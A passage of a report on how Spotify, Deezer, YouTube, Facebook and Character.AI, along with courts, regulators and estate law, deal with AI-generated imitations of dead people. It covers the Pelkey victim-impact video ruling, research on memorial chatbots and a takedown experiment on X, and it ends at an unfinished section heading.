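### Spotify's rules on voices and artist pages

In 2023, Spotify removed the fake Drake and The Weeknd song after Universal Music Group complained about copyright (Michigan Public, 2025). Spotify has since introduced a policy, set out in *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, that allows music to imitate an artist's voice only if that artist has authorised it. Artists can now complain about the imitation itself, without having to find a copyright violation in a song that may not copy anything.

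According to Spotify's *Music that impersonates another artist's voice*, the company needs a claim from the artist or "someone acting on their behalf" because it cannot itself tell an unauthorised clone from a cleared sample or a collaboration. The claimant fills in a legal form and chooses "Publicity / Likeness" as the type of report. Some forms of parody are exempt.

The phrase "someone acting on their behalf" seems broad enough to include an estate or a label like Lost Art. It might even help heirs in places where the law grants no right of publicity after death. A fan who recognises a dead singer's cloned voice apparently has to persuade the estate to complain.

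The voice policy does not fit songs like "Together", which use an artist's name but not their voice. Spotify has a separate "content mismatch" process for these songs, which handles music delivered to the wrong artist's page. Spotify promised to shorten the wait for a review and to let artists report a mismatch before release, according to its announcement, reprinted by MyJoyOnline. It also began testing ways for distributors to stop false deliveries.

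In March 2026 Spotify went further and began testing a feature that would probably have stopped "Together". OECD's *Spotify Launches Artist Profile Protection to Combat AI-Generated Music Misattribution* (2026) reports that the feature lets artists review and approve releases before they appear on their pages. Lost Art could have refused the song without discovering it first. GB News' *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music* describes the test as limited to a select group, with a wider release to follow.

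Approval works only if somebody is there to give or refuse it. A singer who died in 1960 may have records on Spotify through a company that has not looked at the singer's page for years. Spotify could protect such a page by refusing all new songs until somebody proves a connection to the artist, but this would also delay genuine reissues and newly discovered recordings.

Spotify's newest rule covers invented performers. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that Spotify will check whether an artist's name, identity or image appears to come from generative AI. If so, it will label the profile an "AI Persona" and leave its music out of all recommendations, though the account holder can appeal. Listeners can still follow the performer or search for the songs. The label would not apply to Foley, who was a real person, so Spotify could act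 against a fake song on his page only under its other rules.

Spotify does not seem to have published how many impersonation claims it receives or what proportion it accepts, so it is hard to tell whether the new rules have made fakes in dead artists' names rarer.

### What Deezer detects

Deezer, a French streaming service, scans the sound of new tracks for signatures left by AI generators, without waiting for complaints. Since 2025, when it has found these signatures, it has labeled the album and excluded the track from playlists and automatic recommendations. In October 2026, it announced a setting that will let users remove such music from their search results too.

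Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, gives Deezer's latest figures:

- Nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.
- These tracks account for 1–3% of streams.
- Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.
- Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026.

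Deezer received almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the number at nearly 90,000 in July. The company gave the same figure in October, so it is unclear whether growth had stopped by then or the company was repeating an older count.

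Fraudulent streams are plays generated to collect royalties, usually by automated accounts. If the 85% figure still holds, real listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer. The company credits its own measures for the low share. They may well have helped, but most new music by unknown artists attracts few listeners anyway, and Deezer has not published a comparison with a period when it recommended AI tracks normally.

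Deezer withholds royalties only from fraudulent streams, not from all AI music. This should discourage people who upload thousands of songs and have bots play them. It would do less about a song like "Together", because Foley's page has a real audience, and if his fans play a fake out of curiosity, the streams are genuine and the uploader gets paid. Losing recommendations would not matter much either, since fans can go straight to the artist's page.

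Deezer's software can detect that a track probably came from a generator such as Suno or Udio, but not whether the track imitates anyone's voice, or whose. Most of the 90,000 daily tracks may resemble no particular singer. A family could also approve an AI song, as two families did for A. R. Rahman, and the software would still flag it just like a fake.

The software could also miss a real impersonation. Deezer's label is for fully AI-generated music, so a track may not qualify if a living musician sings over real guitars and AI changes only the voice into a dead star's. A human impersonator's recording would have no AI signature to detect.

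Listeners cannot be expected to identify AI songs themselves. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell AI songs from a human one. If McDonald is right, Foley's fans would have done better, but only because they knew Foley's music.

### How YouTube looks for a face

YouTube's likeness detection comes closer to what an estate needs because it looks for a particular person. It resembles Content ID, which compares uploads with rights holders' recordings, but it searches for a face.

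To use YouTube's likeness detection tool, a channel's owner or manager must be over 18, agree to let YouTube use biometric technology, and then submit a government-issued photo ID and a short selfie video. YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. It uses the video to make a mathematical description of their face. In April 2026, YouTube opened the tool to celebrities and their agents, whether or not they have a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026).

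YouTube scans each new upload once for the faces of everyone who has enrolled. It does not scan older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). Possible matches go into a list for review. The enrolled person can ask YouTube to remove a video as a breach of privacy, make a copyright complaint if it reuses their own footage, or leave it online. YouTube may refuse a privacy request, for example because the video is a parody.

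Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four grounds on which the uploader can dispute the claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; no AI was used; or the person does not appear in the video. Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence. The claim does not count as a strike against the uploader's channel, but YouTube warns separately that it suspends accounts for violating people's privacy.

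YouTube has gradually added voices to its likeness detection. In September, Macdonald reported that voice matching would make the results more accurate (*YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, 2026). On 4 December, YouTube announced that it now detects AI-simulated singing voices. It also excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, as Diab explains (*How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026). Flynn describes the changes as new protections for musicians (*YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, 2026).

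### Whether an estate can enrol a dead person

People who have already died cannot meet the selfie requirement, and YouTube does not offer executors or heirs an alternative in its instructions. Google's complaint procedure for Gemini also requires a selfie, so it excludes the dead too. An agency that represents an estate might be able to make a private arrangement, but the April announcement did not mention one.

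This seems to be more a choice about identity checks than a technical limit. A dead actor's films contain many images of his face, and a dead singer's albums contain hours of her voice. YouTube already uses material from living people's channels to help recognise them. It could accept a death certificate and proof of authority in place of the selfie.

YouTube warns that its face-matching tool may also flag real footage of the people who enrol. If the tool were used to match a dead film star's face, the estate might have to look through thousands of real interviews and film scenes to find a few fakes.

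Someone who enrols while alive might keep some protection after death, because YouTube stores the reference for up to three years after the person last signed in and lets the channel's other managers and editors review matches and request removals. YouTube does not say whether it would end the enrolment if it learned of the death.

YouTube has not said how many videos it has removed through the tool. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported in March that creators had flagged relatively few. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said most of the matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". A living video maker may welcome a fan's clip as free publicity, but a father whose son has just died probably would not welcome a fake of him. The low number of requests is therefore weak evidence of how many fakes of the dead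 their families would want removed.

### Complaints for relatives, and a rule that needs none

Families can still use YouTube's ordinary privacy complaint. YouTube normally accepts these complaints only from the person shown, but makes an exception for close family members of someone who has died. YouTube's *Protecting your identity* also mentions legal representatives, and requires verification of the death. These rules apply worldwide, even where the law gives relatives no claim, and they cover people who were never famous.

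Relatives have to find the video themselves and show YouTube that viewers could identify the dead person. YouTube then considers whether the imitation is realistic, whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, and whether the video has value as parody or public information. It also considers whether the video shows a well-known person committing a crime or endorsing a product. A clearly labelled tribute to a dead singer might therefore stay online despite a family's complaint, although the same label would not defeat a likeness claim from a living singer.

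A company that bought a dead star's publicity rights is not family, so it would have to qualify as a legal representative to complain. The star's widow could complain without the company's help, although most American laws in this area would give her no say.

Since January 2024, YouTube's harassment policy has banned videos that realistically simulate dead children, or victims of deadly or well-documented major violence, describing their deaths or what they suffered. Some true-crime channels had used AI to make murdered children narrate their own cases. Any viewer can report such a video, so the rule can protect a child whose parents are dead or cannot bear to search for the clips. The rule does not cover a cloned voice that makes the same child sing a pop song, so the parents would need to make a privacy complaint.

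The table sets out the main options on the three services.

| Service and procedure | Who can use it after a death | What they need | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube likeness detection | No ordinary route for people already dead | The person's own ID and selfie video | Parody, satire and public interest; new uploads only |
| YouTube privacy complaint | Close relatives or legal representatives | Verification of the death; a video in which the person is identifiable | YouTube weighs parody, news value and disclosure |
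| YouTube rule on dead children and victims of violence | Any viewer | A report of the video | Only realistic simulations that describe the death or violence |
| Spotify voice claim | Someone acting for the artist | A legal form stating that the use is unauthorised | Some parody |
| Spotify page mismatch | Whoever manages the artist's page | A report that the song is not the artist's | Does not address cloned voices on other pages |
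| Deezer AI detection | Nobody has to complain | Nothing | Fully AI-generated tracks only; does not identify who is imitated |

### Invented Holocaust victims on Facebook

All the procedures for relatives and estates rely on the dead person having someone to speak for them. In 2025, Facebook pages began attracting large audiences with AI-generated pictures of supposed Holocaust victims. One post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) reports that there was no such victim.

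Other posts used real people. The Auschwitz Memorial complained about a Facebook page called "90's History" that copied names, dates and life stories from the Memorial's posts and added invented faces. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) shows a photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman who died at Auschwitz, beside the page's AI version of her. The Memorial called the posts a "profound act of disrespect" and said they undermined the integrity of history.

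It can take some research to tell the two kinds apart. One post used the name Bluma Kestenberg. For EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale*, investigators looked it up in the victims' database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and found two women with similar names, born in 1889 and 1909. They also found real photographs of victims that someone had altered with AI.

Face matching would not reliably find these fakes. An invented girl has no real face to compare with, and a portrait of a real woman with the wrong face may not match her photograph. The deception depends on a name, as with Foley. The Memorial could recognise the posts because it had written the originals.

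A right for heirs would not solve the problem either. Hannelore Kaufmann is fictional, so she has no relatives. Many real victims lost their entire families, and even Denmark's proposed 50-year right would have expired in the 1990s. The Memorial can complain, but it is neither a relative nor an executor, and its main concern is that false pictures will replace the historical record.

Meta, which owns Facebook, did not act on all the complaints. Jewish News' *Facebook STILL hosting fake AI Holocaust images months after Meta alerted* found that such pictures were still circulating and drawing millions of views months after the newspaper and the Memorial had reported the accounts. In January 2026 about 40 German memorial sites, archives and museums wrote an open letter demanding that platforms combat the fakes. According to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos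 on Facebook*, they warned that the pictures could fuel Holocaust denial.

AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found that some of the pictures carried an "AI content" label but many did not. A label would warn viewers that the picture of the girl on the tricycle is not a photograph, though they might still believe that she existed.

Researchers told AFP that the people making these posts, often in South Asia, do it for money. Facebook could refuse to pay pages that present invented people as Holocaust victims, much as Deezer withholds royalties from fake streams. Facebook would not have to decide who speaks for the dead, and it could check the names against archives like the Memorial's.

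## Private people in an Arizona court video, memorial chatbots and wills

In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot Pelkey dead in a road rage confrontation in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had made the video. Pelkey had never been famous and his own family had made the replica, so nobody claimed that it infringed his rights. But an appeals court vacated the sentence on 30 September 2026 because the judge had relied on statements that Pelkey never made.

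### The script for Pelkey's video

Both drivers had stopped at a red light. According to The Copper Courier, Pelkey got out of his truck and was walking toward Horcasitas's car when Horcasitas shot him. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter after the first jury's guilty verdicts were thrown out. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone.

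Wales had been thinking about her victim impact statement, in which relatives tell the judge how a crime has affected them, since the first trial in 2023. She struggled to find the words and decided that her brother should speak for himself. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that Wales wrote every word of his speech and used AI only to deliver it. The night before the hearing, she told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about her plan. Gattuso had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), she hesitated but changed her mind when she saw the video.

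The figure on the screen first said it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile, so nobody in the room could have mistaken it for an old recording. But the script also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. It had the figure tell Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and say that he believed in forgiveness. Wales also included some real footage of her brother.

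Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He said the forgiveness felt genuine and matched the character he had heard about that day. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him thanking the family for letting Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", which suggests he knew the words were theirs. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

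Oddly, a message of forgiveness came before a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted. The video may have made Pelkey's death feel more real to Judge Lang, or he may have chosen the sentence for other reasons. Ten people spoke at the hearing, and CBS News reported that family and friends had sent Lang nearly 50 letters.

### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC News that he had no advance notice of the video, according to WOKV. He filed notice of an appeal within hours. Lamm accepted that victims have an "unfettered right" to give their views at sentencing, but he questioned how far the judge had relied on the video, Michigan Public reported. He had not objected at the hearing, which made the appeal harder because the appeals court would then correct only an error serious enough to make the sentencing unfair.

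Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format. The state and the family argued that this video was like any other because it clearly credited Wales as its maker, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state added that Wales had been close to her brother and that her script was consistent with a statement he had written himself, which another brother read to the court.

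The three appeals judges rejected this. They compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose* that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfair, but they recorded something that happened. The judges did not object to the real footage, but they wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events" and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought.

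As *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises the ruling, disclosing that the video was artificial did not solve the problem of attribution. Everyone knew that a computer had made the picture and the voice, but the opinions seemed to be Pelkey's when they were his sister's. Labels fail for a different reason in California and New York, where heirs have a right to refuse.

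The judges admitted they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Wales thinks this is unfair to Lang, who by her account spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. But according to Bot Mutiny, the remarks the appeals court quoted refer to it several times. Wales also points out that no jury saw the video, which is a reasonable point because judges routinely hear emotional material and have to discount some of it. However, Lang's comments gave the appeals court little reason to think he had discounted the video.

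The conviction stands and Lang himself will resentence Horcasitas, though Gault found no date for the hearing. Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." The ruling therefore seems to restrict only how she delivers her statement, since she may still tell a judge that her brother would have forgiven his killer but may not use a replica of him to do it.

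The ruling protects the defendant but gives Pelkey no right against imitation, and it would not have applied if Wales had played the video at a funeral. If a different relative had used a replica to demand the maximum sentence, Pelkey's only protection would have been that the defence had a reason to object.

### Jennifer Crecente, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey

Wales knew her brother and had her family's support, but strangers have imitated dead children on Character.AI without asking anyone. The service lets users design chatbots for other people to talk to.

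Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. On 2 October 2024, a phone alert led her father, Drew, to a chatbot with her name and photograph, according to NDTV. The profile described her as a journalism expert who knew about video game news. Her uncle Brian founded the gaming site Kotaku, so the description was probably based on him by mistake.

Drew Crecente used Character.AI's support form to ask the company to remove the chatbot, preserve data about its maker, and take steps to stop anyone making another. Business Insider reported that he received an automated reply with a case number. His brother also complained on X, and the company replied there the same day that it had removed the chatbot, though it may already have been dealing with the form.

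People had used the chatbot in only 69 chats, while The Daily Dot reported that popular characters on the service had received more than 20 million. A company that reviewed only its busiest chatbots would have missed this one, though the family would have objected to even one chat.

A few weeks later, it emerged that users had made chatbots of two dead British girls. Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in 2017, after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023. Character.AI deleted these chatbots too, after journalists pointed them out.

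In 2025, chatbots on Character.AI also imitated Sewell Setzer III, a Florida 14-year-old whose mother had sued the company over his suicide. The company removed them for breaking its terms of service after Fortune (2025) asked about them. It said users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it was constantly expanding a blocklist to prevent characters of this kind.

A blocklist suits this problem fairly well because people who make these chatbots usually want the real name on the profile. But it only covers names someone has thought to add, and it may miss a nickname or a misspelling. It may also block a living person who shares the name. Setzer's name was an obvious one for Character.AI to add because the company was defending a lawsuit about his death.

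These families, like most private families, had no easy legal claim. They had to rely on the company's terms of service, which it could enforce without deciding who had inherited anything.

### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, responded on 8 November 2024 with an open letter to online services explaining how the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to generative AI. The letter mentioned the "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey (Ofcom, 2024).

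The Act mainly regulates services where users encounter material from other users. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024) explains that Ofcom counted chatbot services among these if users can share what a chatbot produces. Ofcom also counted services where people publish their own chatbots, as they do on Character.AI. Text from these chatbots is user-generated content, and the service has the same duties as if a person had written it.

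Those duties are to assess and reduce the risks, and to remove illegal content once the provider knows about it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal but harmful material. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

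However, the Act does not make it illegal to imitate a dead child. The company's duties would clearly apply if a clone of Molly Russell encouraged a user to self-harm. Someone who used a clone of Brianna Ghey to torment her mother might be committing harassment. But a chatbot like the one of Jennifer Crecente, which apparently only chatted about video games, would probably be lawful in Britain, and her father would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

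Ofcom's reading also left out many private memorial chatbots. If a company builds a chatbot of a dead man for his widow alone, no other user sees the output. The service might still fall under the Act if it searches several websites or databases, which is how the Act defines a search engine, according to Taylor Wessing. A chatbot that draws only on the husband's emails does not meet that definition.

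Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, urged Ofcom to clarify and strengthen its approach in LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns* (2025). He was responding to reports that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with children, so his complaint went well beyond clones of the dead.

### What an executor can do and a will can forbid

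An executor is the person a will names to collect a dead person's property, pay the debts and distribute the rest. If there is no will, a court usually appoints a relative to do the same job. Neither has general authority to speak for the dead person. They can act against a replica only if the estate owns a right that the replica infringes.

Where a publicity right survives death, the executor can enforce it until it passes to the heirs. Elsewhere the executor may have to rely on copyright. For example, the copyright in a dead woman's unpublished diary normally belongs to her estate, even if someone else owns the physical book, so her executor might use it against a stranger who trains a chatbot on the diary. But copyright doesn't cover the sound of her voice. Most executors also finish their work within a few years, and a replica could appear decades later.

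People can forbid replicas in their wills, and the ban can bind their beneficiaries. A mother could leave her recordings and any publicity right to a trust and instruct the trustee never to license a clone. She could also leave her son a gift on the condition that he not commission a chatbot of her. Courts often treat wording such as "I would prefer" as a nonbinding wish.

Even a firm instruction needs someone to enforce it. If the son, the daughter and the trustee all want the chatbot, there may be nobody with legal standing who wants to object. It would help to give that standing to an outsider who gains nothing from a licence, such as a friend or a charity.

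A will cannot impose a duty on a stranger, who inherits nothing and has agreed to nothing. It can only determine who holds a right that the law already recognises. England recognises no such right, so if the woman lived there, her ban would apply to her children but not to a former colleague who had saved her voice messages.

### Accounts and messages

The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act is the American law that comes closest to governing the data used to build a memorial chatbot. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed it in 2015, and nearly every state has adopted a version. The act sets out when executors, trustees and similar representatives can obtain a person's electronic records from companies such as Google.

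Under the Act, a choice the user made in the company's own online tool, such as Google's setting for inactive accounts, takes priority over a will or trust. The company's terms of service apply only if the user left no instructions.

It also restricts access to the content of messages more than access to other records. If a man dies without leaving instructions and his son is the executor, the son can usually obtain a catalogue of his father's emails, which shows who wrote to whom and when but would provide little material for a memorial chatbot. He can read the emails themselves only if his father had consented to disclosure.

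If the father did consent, the son gets the messages, but he has to keep them confidential and act in the interests of the estate. Under the Act, a representative's authority also "may not be used to impersonate the user". The drafters were presumably thinking of an executor who logs in and writes to people as the dead man. A daughter who objected to a chatbot could argue that the clause covers chatbots too. The argument seems plausible for a chatbot the executor builds from records obtained under the Act, but much weaker for one her brother makes from emails his father sent him.

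The Act covers records, so it gives nobody control over a voice or a face. Someone who doesn't want to be made into a chatbot can still use it to tell the company to delete their account when they die, which removes the largest store of their writing. Deletion won't remove the copies on other people's phones, and a voice clone needs only a few seconds of audio.

### Robin Williams's trust

Robin Williams, who died in August 2014, planned for this more carefully than most people. *The Hollywood Reporter* reported in 2015 that he had left the rights to his name, voice and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity his lawyers had set up. His trust restricted commercial use of those rights until August 2039, 25 years after his death.

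The restriction binds the foundation, which cannot simply sell an advertiser a digital Williams in 2030. But it delays the exploitation of his image more than it prevents it. California's publicity right lasts for 70 years after death, until 2084, so the foundation could have another 45 years to license him after the restriction ends.

The users who made Sora videos of him in 2025 had no connection with the trust. If the foundation sued one of them, it would bring the claim under California's statute and use the trust only to show that it was the right claimant. The restriction might even reduce the damages, since the foundation could hardly have charged a licence fee before 2039. The foundation would probably have to ask for the statutory minimum of $10,000.

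His daughter Zelda, who objected to the videos, does not own those rights because her father gave them to a charity. The gift kept them from anyone who needed the money, but also from the relatives whom the replicas hurt most.

### The tax on Michael Jackson's likeness

Williams's gift to charity may have had as much to do with tax as with privacy. When Williams died, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was in a dispute with Michael Jackson's estate over the value of Jackson's likeness.

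American estate tax applies to the market value of what a person owned at death, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when both know the relevant facts. After Michael Jackson died in June 2009, his estate valued his name and likeness at $2,105 on its tax return, whereas the IRS initially valued them at $434 million. By the time of the trial, the estate had raised its figure to about $3 million and the IRS had lowered its figure to about $161 million.

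In *Estate of Jackson v. Commissioner* (2021), Judge Mark Holmes of the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's likeness at about $4.15 million as of the day he died. Jackson's records still sold, but allegations of child abuse had damaged his reputation, and he had earned very little from endorsements or merchandise in his last years. The executors later made a great deal of money from shows and other ventures, but Holmes did not count what they had built after Jackson's death. He also thought the IRS's expert had included income from assets other than the likeness.

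At the 2009 top rate of 45%, the tax on the likeness alone would have been about $195 million under the IRS's first valuation and less than $2 million under the judge's.

A tax like this can push heirs towards uses they dislike. Suppose an actress dies in 2026 with $15 million in property and savings, the amount each person can now leave free of federal estate tax. If her likeness is worth another $10 million, her daughter owes 40% of that, or $4 million, normally within nine months. The daughter could pay the tax from the fee for licensing a replica, but if she wants no replicas, she has to find the money elsewhere.

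A will that forbids replicas probably wouldn't reduce the tax, because the tax generally depends on what the actress owned and not on what she lets her heirs do with it. In the worst case, the daughter would owe $4 million for a right she isn't allowed to use. Leaving the right to charity avoids most of the problem through a tax deduction, although a restriction like Williams's could reduce the deduction.

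Gans, Crawford and Blattmachr warned in *Postmortem Rights of Publicity* (2008) that states creating these rights could also be creating federal tax bills. The newer replica laws add to the risk because heirs who can charge for films and songs as well as T-shirts own something more valuable. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting people extinguish the commercial right when they die, while leaving relatives a right to object that nobody can sell. The IRS would have little to tax because the remaining right would have no market price.

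Hardly any private families will face this, since their estates are too small and their relatives' voices have no market value.

### What people say they want

*Digital Cloning of the Dead* (Iwasaki, 2024) tested how much a dead person's wishes matter to the public. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident and whose friends and family were considering a digital replica of her. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that she had consented or that she had refused. The replica was socially acceptable to 58% of those who read that she had consented and 3% of those who read that she had refused.

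Participants were randomly assigned the version they read, so the stated wish almost certainly caused the difference. The result strongly supports letting people forbid replicas of themselves, which most of the laws described so far do badly or not at all. It supports replicas in general less strongly, since about 40% of participants did not accept one even with consent, and 59% said they would not want a replica of themselves.

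The experiment compared cases where the dead person had clearly consented to being replicated with cases where they had clearly refused. Most people leave no instructions either way, and the experiment cannot show what the public thinks relatives should do then. But since a majority did not want to be replicated, a rule that treats silence as consent would often go against the dead person's wishes. Participants were also judging a stranger in a story, and they might feel differently about a member of their own family.

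In *AI Afterlife as Digital Legacy*, Lei and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in more depth about being imitated by AI after death. Interviewees worried about whether an AI version would stay consistent with who they were and whether it would intrude on the relatives it was meant to support. Someone could therefore want a chatbot that answers questions about family history but object to one that sends birthday messages for thirty years, so a single yes or no to being imitated may be too crude. The interviews don't show how common each view is.

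Stacey Wales seems to be among those who would agree. According to OPB, after making her brother's video she stepped into her closet and recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needed her voice. The recording would make it easy to clone her voice and shows she was thinking of a clone, but it doesn't establish what her family may have the clone say.

### Consent and retirement for memorial chatbots

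Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, describe the choices a designer makes when building a chatbot of a dead person. One is who creates it. Some people create their own while alive, and relatives or strangers create others after the person dies. Another is whether the chatbot stays as the person was at death or keeps changing, perhaps by learning about and commenting on new events.

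Morris and Brubaker also distinguish "reincarnation", in which the chatbot speaks as the dead person, from "representation", in which it speaks about them. A representation might answer, "Your father usually voted for the Greens", while a reincarnation would say, "I'd vote for the Greens." They expect reincarnation to be riskier, partly because a mourner may come to treat the chatbot as the person.

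The distinction between reincarnation and representation closely fits the appeals court's ruling in the Pelkey case, although the ruling concerned a judge rather than a mourner. Wales's video was a reincarnation speaking words that Pelkey had not written. If she read the script herself, it would become a representation, and the listener could ask how she knows. A chatbot company could similarly have its product cite a letter or recording for each answer and indicate when there is none. This would disappoint some users, since many presumably use the service to hear the dead person speak in the first person.

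Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish the person whose data a memorial chatbot uses, the person who holds that data after the death, and the person who talks to the chatbot. They use three invented services to illustrate how these people's interests can conflict.

In the first, a woman uploads her grandmother's messages and enjoys talking to the resulting chatbot, until the free trial ends and it starts recommending a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a chatbot for her eight-year-old son, and it begins to suggest that they will meet again. In the third, an old man secretly buys a 20-year subscription for his adult children. One of them finds the constant messages exhausting, but she cannot cancel because her father signed the contract.

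Only the grandmother's case is mainly about missing consent. The old man agreed to everything, so a law that requires only the dead person's permission would allow his chatbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both the person imitated and the person who will talk to the imitation. They would also limit these services to adults and require companies to be open about the risks. China's rules against offering minors virtual relatives already do part of this.

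Their other main proposal is a dignified way to retire a chatbot, perhaps with a kind of digital funeral. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid this, because mourners who say goodbye stop paying. A good procedure would have to settle who can request it. If a widow talks to the chatbot every evening and her son wants it gone, switching it off for everyone would deprive her of it, and she might experience that as a second death. Letting the son block its messages would protect him from contact and let her keep using it, though he would still know it exists.

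A company can also shut down, ending all its chatbots at once, whatever its customers want. Contracts could require notice, a chance to save the original recordings, and deletion of the model afterwards. Deletion also protects the dead person, because a buyer of the failed company might otherwise acquire thousands of working replicas.

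## What tests of takedown systems found

Most of the protections described so far depend on a website removing content after a complaint. Few researchers have tested how often websites do this, and no published test seems to have involved a dead person. The clearest experiment used nude images of invented women. In 2024, X removed every image that researchers reported for copyright infringement and none that they reported under its rule against non-consensual nudity.

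A takedown system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Five of them matter here:

- **Share removed:** how much of the reported material the host takes down.
- **Time to removal:** how long that takes, counted either from the complaint or from the upload.
- **Views before removal:** how many people see the material first.
- **Re-upload rate:** how much of the removed material comes back, whether identical or altered.
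- **Wrongful removals:** how much of what the host removes was lawful.

A high success rate advertised by a paid takedown firm is the company's own claim, and it covers only the first measure. The firm could raise its rate by sending notices only to sites that usually comply.

### Fifty nude images on X

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used AI to make five pictures, each of a different woman nude from the waist up. They ran the faces through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts, with hashtags such as "#porn".

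The researchers waited at least ten days to see whether X would remove anything unprompted, then reported the posts, posing as the women pictured. They reported half under X's policy on non-consensual nudity, which covers sexual deepfakes. For the other half, they sent notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that protects hosts that act promptly on valid notices from liability for users' copyright infringement.

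| Outcome after 21 days | Copyright notices | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time from report to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X removed all the reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even so, the difference between the two methods is too large to attribute to chance.

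### Why the copyright notices worked

The obvious explanation is legal liability. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its protection from lawsuits, whereas in 2024 no federal law required X to act on a nudity report. Li told the University of Michigan's news service that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

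The experiment supports this but does not quite prove it, because the two forms also asked for different things. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. The nudity form required official identification, which does not exist for an invented woman, so X may have treated those reports as incomplete. However, X asked for more information when the researchers sent a copyright notice that was too brief in an earlier trial, whereas in the main experiment it sent nothing to the accounts it took no action against.

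The results also come from one company, X, in one year, and from new accounts with very few followers. X might have responded differently to a post with a million views. All the pictures showed young white women. A moderator can also see at once that a picture is sexual, but may not know whose voice is in a song or whether the singer's estate agreed to its use.

The copyright result probably applies better to the dead than the nudity result does, because an executor can sign a notice for copyright that belongs to the estate. A son who inherited the copyright in his mother's selfies could complain if a stranger posted one, and perhaps if the stranger had altered it. He would have no copyright claim over a new video that copied none of her pictures or recordings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Law of One's Own* that copyright is a poor tool even for living victims, because it was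 designed for owners of creative work.

A copyright complaint can also expose the family, because X emails the uploader a copy of the notice, including the sender's name and address. This would be a serious drawback for parents tormented by a stranger impersonating their dead child.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule

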